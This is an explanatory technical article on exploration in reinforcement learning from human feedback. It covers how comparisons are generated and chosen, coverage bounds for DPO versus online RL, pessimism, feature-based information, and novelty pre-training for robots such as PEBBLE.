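# Exploration in reinforcement learning from human feedback: how it decides what the reward model learns from

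## How preference-based training works and where exploration enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. A designer has to supply the rule that sets the reward, and a good rule is hard to find for tasks like scrambling an egg or answering a question helpfully. RLHF uses human judgement instead. People compare pairs of behaviours and pick the one they prefer, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the system trains to earn high scores from that network. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to two groups who proposed it independently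 in 2011. Researchers have since used it on simulated robots, video games and, most visibly, chatbots.

The reward model learns only from behaviour that the system produced and a rater then compared. Exploration refers to the choices that determine this behaviour.

### The training loop

The system under training is a policy, a rule that gives each possible action or response a probability. In robot control the policy moves a simulated body, and the resulting sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. Raters watch short clips of it, called segments. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran three processes side by side:

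1. The policy acts and produces trajectories, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program cuts pairs of segments, one to two seconds long, out of those trajectories and sends them to a person, who picks one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

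The refitted reward model feeds back into the first process. The policy changes, and the changed policy produces new trajectories to compare.

For a language model, a prompt takes the place of the starting state and a whole response takes the place of the trajectory. Training usually begins from a reference policy, a model already trained on human-written answers. It writes two responses to each prompt, a rater picks one, and the rest of the process is the same as before. Some projects collect comparisons only once, from the starting model (offline training). Others collect new comparisons as the policy changes (online training). Commercial practice can fall between the two. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a typical contract as weekly batches of comparisons over about six weeks. Exploration is still a problem in offline training, but whoever collects the dataset has to solve it,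 as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### From comparisons to rewards

A comparison is not a score, so fitting a reward model takes an assumption that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

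$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For robot clips, Christiano and colleagues use the same formula with the reward summed over the steps of each clip. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the raters' actual choices most probable, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

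$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected.

Take three responses to one prompt, with invented rewards: A has 1, B has 0 and C has 2. Raters should then prefer A to B 73% of the time, C to A also 73% of the time, and C to B 88% of the time. A label saying that A beat B adds 0.31 to the loss; the opposite label adds 1.31. Now raise every reward by ten, to 11, 10 and 12. All the differences stay the same, so all the probabilities do, and no quantity of comparisons could tell the two sets of rewards apart. (Doubling the rewards is another matter. It would push A's share against B from 73% to 88%, which the labels could reveal.)

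Preference labels leave the absolute level of the rewards undetermined, but this is harmless. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A missing difference between responses is a problem. Suppose raters compare responses A and B a thousand times and never see C. Their labels determine the gap between A and B but don't constrain C, so a reward of −5 for C fits them as well as +5. The score the network gives C then depends on how it happens to generalise. Comparing C with B would also place C relative to A, since differences add.

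### Trading reward against distance from the starting model

A language model trained only to maximise the learned score can drift towards text on which that score is unreliable. The standard objective therefore charges a price for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

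The KL divergence is the average, over responses the policy itself writes, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference policy would rarely write. The number $\beta$ sets the price. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

Each response's reference probability is multiplied by an exponential factor for its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reference policy writes A 50% of the time, B 49%, and C, the best of the three, only 1%.

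| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Solution, β = 1 | Solution, β = 0.2 | β = 0.2, if the reward model gives C a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 71% | 25% | 99.3% |
| B | 0 | 49% | 25% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| C | 2 | 1% | 4% | 75% | 0.01% |

When $\beta$ is large, the policy stays near its starting point and C remains rare. A small $\beta$ makes C the most likely response if the reward model scores it correctly. In the last column, $\beta$ is equally small but C's score is wrong, as could happen if no rater ever saw it, and C becomes very rare. Values used in practice can be much smaller than 0.2. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following model. At 0.02, an error of 0.1 in a reward difference changes the odds between two responses by a factor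 of about 148.

The solution can also be rearranged to give the reward, $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. Rafailov and colleagues substitute this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy directly on the labels. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate reward network, but the policy still encodes a reward that depends on the same comparisons.

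### Two decisions: what to produce and what to compare

Exploration enters this loop twice. Behaviour generation determines which trajectories or responses exist, and query selection determines which of them go to a rater and in what pairs.

Robot control has clear examples of both. RUNE, the method in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), changes behaviour generation. It adds a bonus to the learned reward based on uncertainty in the reward model, which steers the robot towards movements whose value is still uncertain given the existing labels. Christiano and colleagues instead changed query selection. Their program sampled many pairs of segments from existing trajectories, used several reward models to predict which segment in each pair a rater would prefer, and sent raters the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

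The same split exists for language models. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) changes behaviour generation by adding one term to the DPO loss, which shifts the policy's probability towards responses its starting model would rarely write. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and an algorithm chooses two of them for the rater.

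Generating behaviours and choosing which ones to compare are separate decisions, and doing one well can't make up for neglecting the other. If all 100 candidates share a flaw, no rule for picking two will show a rater a candidate without it. When a robot finds a new way of walking, the reward model learns nothing from it until someone compares it with another. Generating behaviour is harder in control because the learner can't call up an arbitrary trajectory and, as Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note, has to reach it by acting. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the resulting choice between visiting states that look good now and visiting states that may be bad but would help it learn the reward. A language model has no physical world to move through, since appending a word to a text always has the same result. Its difficulty is that there are so many possible responses, and it can get feedback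 only on those it writes.

### Passive and active exploration

Dwaracherla and colleagues call exploration passive when the two responses in a comparison are just two samples from the language model, so any variety comes from the randomness of sampling. Active exploration uses earlier feedback to decide what to produce or compare next. The distinction is slightly less clear in online training, where earlier feedback has already changed the policy that generates the samples, but passive exploration still has no rule for choosing the comparisons whose labels would be most informative.

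Passive exploration often works. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it has brought measurable gains, but argue that it wastes labels when good behaviour is unlikely to turn up by chance. In the table above, for example, once the reward model has wrongly scored C at zero, the policy writes C about once in 7,500 responses, so a rater would see it in roughly one pair out of 3,700. Xie and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for a choice between just two responses. With an unfavourable reference policy, passive exploration can remain clearly short of the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

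Active methods need to estimate what the existing labels leave uncertain. A comparison can be hard to predict for two reasons, and the difference matters for this estimate. One is noise from raters, who disagree with each other, change their minds and make mistakes. More labels help measure this noise but don't remove it. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the reward itself and shrinks as comparisons are collected.

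A common way to tell a close choice from one the reward model hasn't learned to predict is to use an ensemble: several reward models, or several output heads on one network, that fit the same labels but may disagree on other pairs. In an ensemble of four, all four models might give the first response in one pair a 50% chance of winning. For another pair, two might give it 95% and two 5%. The average is 50% both times. One more label on the first pair would add little information because the models all predict a toss-up, but a label on the second would count heavily against two of them. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that one popular selection rule, which ranks pairs by the average entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the models' predictions, favors the toss-ups.

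Ensemble members that are too similar can agree and all be wrong, so designers try to keep them different. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on a different random resample of the labels. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes small heads on top of a frozen language model, with a penalty that keeps each head near its own random starting point. To account for rater noise, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which caps any predicted preference at 95% and prevents a single mistaken label from forcing an extreme reward.

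### Why ordinary exploration methods do not carry over directly

The textbook exploration problem is a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Pulling a lever reveals its payout, so the gambler learns about a machine by trying it. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) separates trying from learning: the gambler always receives the payout but sees it only after paying a fee. Pulling a doubtful lever is then pointless unless the gambler also pays to look. The usual remedy, optimism, means acting as if uncertain options were as good as the data allow. Optimism can be used to choose a lever but not to decide when to pay, because the fee is always immediate and the benefit comes later. The problem is also measurably harder. Worst-case regret, the total shortfall against always making the best choice, grows as $n^{2/3}$ over $n$ rounds, compared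 with $n^{1/2}$ for the ordinary gambler. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000.

In RLHF, each query gives the learner a comparison between two responses rather than a reward for either one, so what it learns about one response depends on the other. Li and Yan see the central difficulty as finding pairs whose reward difference is both uncertain and relevant to improving the policy.

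The separation does have an advantage, because a robot can learn how its body moves without a rater. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, therefore count interactions with the environment separately from questions to raters. Their procedure keeps a set of reward functions consistent with the labels so far, and requests a comparison between a new trajectory and a fixed one only when those functions disagree about the new one. They prove that it needs no more interactions than the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm, and that the number of questions depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long training runs. The proof assumes that the true reward lies in a known class of functions and that the curve linking reward differences to choices is known and never too flat. These are strong assumptions to make about human opinions of text. The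 procedure also relies on the underlying algorithm to explore.

The two counts should be kept apart because labels take the most time and money, although estimates of how much vary widely. The contractors who worked with Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair of clips. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its own pairs cost 0.10 to 0.70 US dollars each. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.30 dollars for a human-labelled example, based on a single crowdwork project, and about one cent for one language model to write an example and another to label it.

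When a machine rater is that cheap, there is less reason to choose each question carefully, but the low price does less to reduce the need for care in generating behaviour. In the same experiments, most of the gain from machine-made data came from the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the models stopped improving or got slightly worse. Banerjee and colleagues think a plausible reason is that every example came from one small generator and one judge, so each further sample added less new information.

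## How gaps in the comparisons become errors in the reward model and the policy

Most gaps in the comparisons are partial. Raters see some kind of response only a few times, the reward model roughly estimates its reward, and training then makes the policy produce far more or far less of it. The harm from a rough estimate depends on how far the policy moves from the responses that raters compared, which is usually measured by coverage.

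### Coverage as a ratio of probabilities

Write $\mu$ for the distribution that the compared responses came from, which under passive exploration is often the reference policy, and $\pi$ for a policy that training might produce. The data cover $\pi$ with constant $K$ if

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} \le K \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

The ratio matters because it limits how much the reward model's average error can grow when the policy changes. In the three-response example of the previous section, the reference policy writes C only 1% of the time. Suppose the reward model is exact on A and B but wrong by 1 on C. Its squared error, averaged over the reference policy's responses, is only 0.01. For a policy that writes C 75% of the time, the same reward model has an average squared error of 0.75, because C is 75 times as frequent. In general, the average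 squared error under $\pi$ is at most $K$ times the average under the data.

Theoretical results differ in which policies the data have to cover:

| Kind of coverage | Policies that must satisfy the bound | Smallest $K$ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Every possible policy | 100 |
| Near the reference | Every policy within a chosen KL divergence of it (here 0.1) | about 8 |
| One good policy | Only the policy that training aims for (here the solution at β = 0.2) | about 75 |

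Global coverage is impractical for text. It must hold for every policy, including one that always writes the reference policy's least likely response, so $K$ must be at least one divided by that response's probability. A response of 100 tokens (words or word pieces), each with probability one half, has a probability of about $8\times10^{-31}$. The policies reached in training can also be very far from the reference policy. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite an earlier training run by Bai and colleagues in which the average ratio passed $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, one of which they had used to collect data for the other. They conclude that the coverage constant probably becomes extremely large in realistic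 cases.

### What direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning each need

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used these definitions to distinguish two training methods that many people had treated as equivalent. Both learn from the same fixed comparisons of the reference policy's responses. DPO does this without generating new responses, while the reinforcement learning method generates responses from the policy throughout training and computes the KL penalty on them. Song and colleagues call the second method online, although no rater sees the new responses.

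DPO provably needs global coverage, while coverage near the reference policy is enough for the reinforcement learning method. Both proofs assume that the learned reward is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses, with mean squared error $\varepsilon$. The trained policy's shortfall against the best policy is then at most proportional to $K\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $K$ is the global coverage constant for DPO and the local one for reinforcement learning. The trained policy falls short only if the learned reward misjudges the difference between one of its responses and a response from the best policy. The mean squared error over such pairs can exceed the error over pairs from the reference policy by a factor of at most $K$ for each response, or $K^2$ in total. Taking the square root gives the factor of $K$ in the bound.

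The negative result for DPO comes from a small example with three possible responses, of which the reference policy produces only the first two. A policy can give each of those two slightly less probability than the best policy would. The rewards it implies for them are then both too low by the same small amount, so it passes any test of accuracy on the data. Probabilities must sum to one, so the missing probability goes to the third response. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward error of 0.01 puts 9.5% of the probability there. Because the reference policy never produces the third response, the KL divergence is infinite and the training objective is minus infinity. The DPO loss does not reflect this because the third response appears in no comparison.

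Reinforcement learning avoids this failure if the reward model's scores are bounded between $-R$ and $R$, which designers can enforce by clipping them. The exact solution from the previous section gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r/\beta - \log Z$, and neither term can exceed $R/\beta$ in size. The KL divergence from the reference policy is therefore at most $2R/\beta$, so policies farther away can be ignored.

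The separation holds, but it does not guarantee that reinforcement learning is safe. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the permitted divergence is 20, which is large. Song and colleagues warn that even a modest KL divergence can allow an enormous probability ratio: a policy with a divergence of 2 might write one response 10% of the time when the reference policy writes it about 485 million times less often. The infinite penalty is also an idealisation, since a language model normally gives every string a nonzero probability. The construction proves that a bad policy can fit the data well, but it does not prove that DPO will usually find such a policy.

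An experiment by Song and colleagues gives some support to the mechanism. They changed DPO only by adding a KL penalty, computed on responses the policy generates during training, and used no new labels. On a Reddit summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, while the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. Full reinforcement learning still did better, and they accept that coverage may not explain all of its advantage. They suggest that a separate reward model may also generalise better.

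### Whether covering one good policy is enough

If the data cover only one good policy, raters don't have to compare countless bad answers, but a bad answer they never compared may get a high score by accident, and training will steer the policy toward it. The standard remedy is pessimism, which means judging each response by the low end of the range of scores that the data allow. Song and colleagues conjectured that a KL penalty doesn't provide enough pessimism to solve this problem.

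Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) give an example of this problem in DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. The reference policy writes a safe response, with reward 0.5, half of the time. Two rare responses have probability 0.0005 each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and all remaining responses have reward 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The labels then contain no information about which is better, and the fitted reward may rank them the wrong way round. If it does, and $\beta$ is 0.05, the policy trained with DPO writes the rare response with reward 0 about 96% of the time. A larger $\beta$ would prevent this, but Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of $\beta$ works well in a harder version of the example, because a penalty strong enough to prevent the mistake also stops the policy from improving.

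Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO, replacing the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with the ratio plus its logarithm. This adds a chi-squared divergence penalty. A KL penalty lets a response's probability grow by a factor that is exponential in $1/\beta$, whereas the new penalty limits the growth to roughly $1/\beta$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is about 22,000 under the KL penalty and about 11 under the new one. In the example above, the worthless response would get about 0.5% of the probability instead of 96%. They prove that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, with a shortfall that shrinks as $\sqrt{K/n}$ for $n$ comparisons, where $K$ is now the average ratio under that one policy.

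A later result seems to suggest the opposite. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that with a KL penalty the data need only cover the optimal policy, even if training uses the fitted rewards as they are, without pessimism. They argue that if rewards run from 0 to 1, every policy worth considering is already within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference policy. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise describes coverage of the optimal policy as necessary and sufficient when the learner makes a single choice, as in writing one response to a prompt.

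The results are compatible because they use different objectives and different standards for an acceptable bound. Wu and colleagues measure the shortfall on the objective that includes the KL penalty, and they accept a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which appears explicitly in their bound for online learning. That factor is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ at $\beta = 0.02$. Huang and colleagues measure plain reward and want a guarantee that remains useful when $\beta$ is small. So Song and colleagues' conjecture is wrong if any finite factor is acceptable, but close to right for any number of labels that someone could afford.

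### Which reward differences the labels determine

A ratio of probabilities does not account for similarities between responses, but reward models generalise, so a label on one joke changes the scores of similar jokes. The simplest case to study is a linear reward, $r(x,y) = \theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists $d$ known features of the response and training estimates their weights $\theta$. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses this case, which corresponds to refitting only the last layer of a language model.

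A label depends only on the difference between two rewards, and so only on the difference between two lists of features, $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_{i1}) - \phi(x_i,y_{i2})$. Add up what the pairs contribute:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top.$$

Each term is an outer product, a table of the products of every pair of entries in $z_i$, including each entry with itself. For any unit-length direction $v$, $v^\top\Lambda v$ is the total squared difference between the compared responses along $v$. In the Bradley-Terry model, a pair whose first response wins with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)\,z_iz_i^\top$ to the information about the weights. Since $p(1-p)$ is at most $1/4$, the standard error of the estimated weight along $v$ (the typical size of its chance error) is at least $2/\sqrt{v^\top\Lambda v}$.

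Suppose that in 100 pairs, one response is one unit more detailed than the other and equally funny, and that in one further pair, the responses differ only by one unit of humour. The totals are 100 for detail and 1 for humour, so the standard errors are at least 0.2 and 2 respectively. An error of 2 is the difference between a 50% preference and an 88% preference, so these labels don't establish whether raters like or dislike humour.

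Showing raters funny responses would not be enough to fix this, because a pair of equally funny responses adds nothing to the total for humour. Pairs can also fail to separate two features. If the more detailed response in each of fifty pairs is also funnier by the same amount, the total is 100 along the direction in which both features rise together and zero along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. A lopsided comparison also gives less information than a close one. If the rewards differ by 3, raters prefer the better response 95% of the time, and the label carries less than a fifth of the information of a label on an evenly matched pair with the same difference in features.

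Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted weights converge at a rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$, but their measure of error weights each direction by its total in $\Lambda$, so a large error in humour adds little to the measured error. That error can still mislead a policy that picks whatever scores highest, and they construct cases in which such a policy's expected shortfall stays above 0.1 however many comparisons it has. A pessimistic policy, which ranks responses by a lower bound on their estimated reward, improves at the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate under the same conditions. In the example above, it would rank a joke with an estimated advantage of 1.5 and a standard error of 2 below a detailed answer with an estimated advantage of 1 and a standard error of 0.2, because subtracting two standard errors gives −2.5 for the joke and 0.6 for the answer. While labels are still being collected, the same uncertainty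 is a reason to show the joke to a rater.

Generalisation can also fill gaps in the comparisons. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 features each and generated 10,000 comparisons among only 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50, but both DPO and reinforcement learning made it more likely because the 50 varied in all 16 features. In another simulation, where the responses had no features in common, DPO raised the average probability of the responses outside the data, although their rewards were random.

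In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) therefore define coverage through features. In every direction, the features of the target policy's responses may vary at most $K$ times as much as those in the data. This $K$ can be far smaller than the largest ratio of probabilities. But they prove that for any method that learns only from $n$ comparisons of the starting model's responses, the worst-case error shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{K/n}$. So offsetting a hundredfold increase in $K$ takes a hundred times as many comparisons, unless new comparisons come from a policy that has already improved.

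### From single responses to whole trajectories

In robot control, a policy's actions affect which situations it encounters next, so the data have to cover situations as well as actions. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) defines coverage for multi-step problems by comparing how often the target policy and the data-collecting policy reach each combination of state and action. Preference labels add a complication because a rater judges a whole clip, and the label doesn't show how good any single step was.

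Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) handle this in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* by adding the features of all the steps in a trajectory. If the reward of each step is linear in its features, the total reward is linear in these sums, and the matrix $\Lambda$ works as before, with $z$ now the difference between the two trajectories' summed features. However, opposite feature values can cancel when they are added. If a walking robot leans forward for half a clip and backward for the other half, its total lean may be zero, and comparing the clip with an upright one then gives no information about the weight on leaning.

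Their algorithm keeps a growing mixture of the states and actions that earlier policies visited. In each phase, it generates trajectories with those policies, has raters compare them with trajectories from a fixed baseline policy, and refits the reward. It then improves the policy, adding a bonus for poorly covered states and actions. The proof splits the error in a trajectory's predicted reward into two factors. The first is the error in the fitted weights, measured through the matrix. The second is large when the trajectory's summed features point in a direction where the matrix has a small total.

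The second factor can't stay large for long, because comparing a poorly covered trajectory increases the total in that direction. In one dimension, if the total starts at 1 and each comparison adds 1, the squared uncertainties are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Over 1,000 comparisons they sum to only about 7.5. The existing version of this argument, the elliptical potential lemma, relied on rewards for individual steps. Du and colleagues made it work for differences between whole trajectories.

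In the resulting guarantee, the part of the shortfall due to limited feedback shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons in each phase, so halving it could take 16 times as many. The theorem also assumes known features and a baseline whose trajectories don't cancel out the differences that matter. But comparisons make up a small share of all the experience the algorithm collects, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy goes through many updates. In slides for their conference talk, Du and colleagues report shares of 0.96%, 0.49% and 0.25% for 50, 100 and 200 updates per phase, in a small test environment with 22 states. They advise asking raters about regions that the policy rarely visits or that the best policy is likely to visit.

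### How a rare response takes over or disappears

Suppose that 0.1% of the reference policy's responses are in verse, and that raters like them exactly as much as ordinary answers. Raters compare 10,000 passively sampled pairs. Those pairs contain 20,000 responses, so about 20 pairs include one verse answer and one ordinary answer. If the ordinary answers all have the same reward, only these 20 pairs provide information about the difference in reward between verse and ordinary answers, and the standard error of that difference is $2/\sqrt{20}$, or about 0.45.

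The policy then trains on the fitted rewards with $\beta = 0.1$, and a modest error becomes a large one:

| Estimated advantage of verse (true value 0) | Share of verse after training |
|---|---|
| 0.89 too low (two standard errors) | 0.00001% |
| Correct | 0.1% |
| 0.45 too high (one standard error) | 8% |
| 0.89 too high (two standard errors) | 88% |

In the last row, the policy answers almost everything in verse. The true reward is unchanged, while the KL penalty lowers the objective by about 0.58. For any one type of response, an overestimate of two standard errors or more happens by chance only about 2% of the time, but a language model has many rare types. If 100 independent types each made up 0.1% of responses, the chance of at least one such overestimate would be about 90%.

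A larger $\beta$ would limit the effect of this error. At $\beta = 1$, the same overestimate raises the share of verse only to 0.24%, but the policy also gains much less from the rewards that the model estimates correctly. More comparisons of verse with ordinary answers would also help. Raters would need to judge about 300 such pairs to keep the share below 1% even after an overestimate of two standard errors. Passive sampling would take about 150,000 pairs to produce those 300, but someone who knew where the gap was could request them directly.

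The opposite error, underrating a good kind of response, is harder to notice. Suppose verse is instead better than ordinary answers by 0.5, so that it wins 62% of comparisons. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a correct reward model, its share should rise from 0.1% to 13%. If the advantage estimated from the 20 labels is two standard errors too low, it is −0.42, and the share falls to about one response in 68,000. A further 10,000 pairs from the new policy would have only a 25% chance of including any verse. With $\beta = 0.02$, verse would appear about once in 1.5 trillion responses.

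Collecting new comparisons from the trained policy therefore corrects an overrating of verse much better than an underrating. When verse is overrated and makes up 88% of responses, about 2,000 of the next 10,000 pairs compare it with something else, and the standard error of the gap drops to about 0.04. If verse is underrated, the policy produces almost none for raters to compare, so the error persists. One safeguard is to keep sampling from the starting model, or reference policy. The online algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyse draws one response in every pair from it, so verse would still appear in about one pair in 1,000, however low the reward model scored it.

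## Producing the first behaviour for raters to compare

A language model usually starts preference training with a reference policy that already writes readable answers, whereas a simulated robot usually starts with random weights. There are no labels yet to improve the robot's behaviour, so its first clips all show much the same useless twitching, and a person has little basis for judging which of two clips is the better attempt at walking. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based robot control, accounts for this by having one of its simulated raters skip a pair if neither clip earns enough of the true reward. Starting from human demonstrations would avoid the problem, but good demonstrations are hard to get.

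### PEBBLE: practice before questions

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the robot practise before anyone rates it. For the first 10,000 time steps, it earns reward only for reaching states unlike the ones it has already visited, where a state is a list of numbers describing the robot's body and surroundings. The aim is a high state entropy,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s)\big],$$

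where $p(s)$ is the density of the robot's visits around state $s$. Entropy is high when the visits are spread thinly over many states.

Nobody can compute $p$ directly for a body with continuous joints, but distances between recorded states give an estimate. If the $k$-th nearest of $N$ recorded states is at distance $d$, then about $k$ of the $N$ states lie in a ball of radius $d$. The ball's volume grows as $d^q$ in $q$ dimensions, so the density is roughly proportional to $k/(N d^q)$, and $-\log p$ is $q\log d$ plus a constant. Dropping the constants leaves the reward that PEBBLE uses:

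$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert,$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of the current state. For a robot on a track that has recorded four positions, in metres, the rewards are:

| Position | Distance to nearest | Reward, k = 1 | Distance to second nearest | Reward, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.2 | −1.61 |
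| 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 2.2 | 0.79 |

The isolated position gets the highest reward. If the robot then stops at 2.2, the reward with $k=1$ is only −2.30, because 2.3 is just 0.1 away. With $k=2$ it is still 0.64, so a larger $k$ keeps the reward for a new region high until the robot has been there several times.

After this practice period, PEBBLE follows the usual loop of comparing clips, refitting the reward model (here an ensemble of three networks) and training the policy. It also recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever new labels change the reward model. This is necessary because PEBBLE trains its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, and each step is stored with the reward calculated at the time. For steps from the practice period, that reward was a novelty score unrelated to the task. Relabelling makes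 those steps usable as training data for the task. Christiano and colleagues had avoided out-of-date rewards by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but those need far more of it.

Lee and colleagues tested pre-training and relabelling on Quadruped-walk, in which a four-legged robot learns to walk, with 1,400 labels and ten runs per variant. The simulated rater always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Relabelling alone improved performance a lot. Adding pre-training made learning faster and the final policy better. They also added pre-training to their own version of Christiano and colleagues' method, and it helped on Quadruped-walk and on the two-legged Walker-walk. They did not claim a gain on the third task, Cheetah-run.

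Their explanation is that varied clips lead to a better reward model. That is plausible, but the clips from pre-training fill only the first labelling session, which supplied 70 of the 1,400 labels on Quadruped-walk. Pre-training also gives the policy a head start in learning to move, so the ablation changed both the clips and the policy's starting point. Showing raters the varied clips and then restarting the policy from random weights would separate the two effects.

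The head start is also easy to lose. PEBBLE keeps the pre-trained policy but resets the Q-network, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found that performance dropped sharply when training switched to the learned reward, especially with wrong labels. It therefore trains the reward model to predict the novelty reward during pre-training, so that the policy, Q-network and reward model can all carry over. With 30% of the labels wrong, this made the drop smaller and the recovery faster on both walking tasks. The drawback is that the reward model starts out favouring novelty, a bias that training on the labels then has to correct.

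### When novelty is a poor guide

Pre-training on state entropy is still common. *PB²* (2025), a method that trains several policies side by side, applies it to each policy before collecting any feedback. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, use it for a simulated robot arm that produces one trajectory per round, and the rater is a model that reads images. Without pre-training, their first query could draw on only about one trajectory. They acknowledge that pre-training this way conflicts with their eventual aim of training physical robots, because an arm rewarded only for novelty may do unwanted things.

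Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, start the same way, with pre-training, when they train a drone to fly continuous loops. They choose the first pairs of clips at random because there is no reward model yet to guide the choice. With 1,000 simulated labels, their full method reached 88% of the score that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with a handwritten reward function. They did not test the method without pre-training, so the contribution of pre-training is unknown. It did not solve the exploration problem, because agents often failed to get beyond an initial half-flip.

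The same experiment shows how hard it is to guess what people will prefer. The person who wrote the reward function also compared clips by eye, and their choices matched its ranking on only 60.7% of pairs, excluding ties. Unlike that reward function, a novelty score contains no information about the task.

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot at a desk. The robot could find endless new states by waving its arm around or hitting the desk at various speeds, but the tasks people are likely to want involve the drawer and the objects. The distance in PEBBLE's reward makes this problem worse when the body has many joints. If an arm's pose differs from its nearest recorded neighbour by 1 in each of ten coordinates, the distance is 3.16. Also opening the drawer by 0.3 increases the distance to only 3.18, which adds less than 0.005 to the reward.

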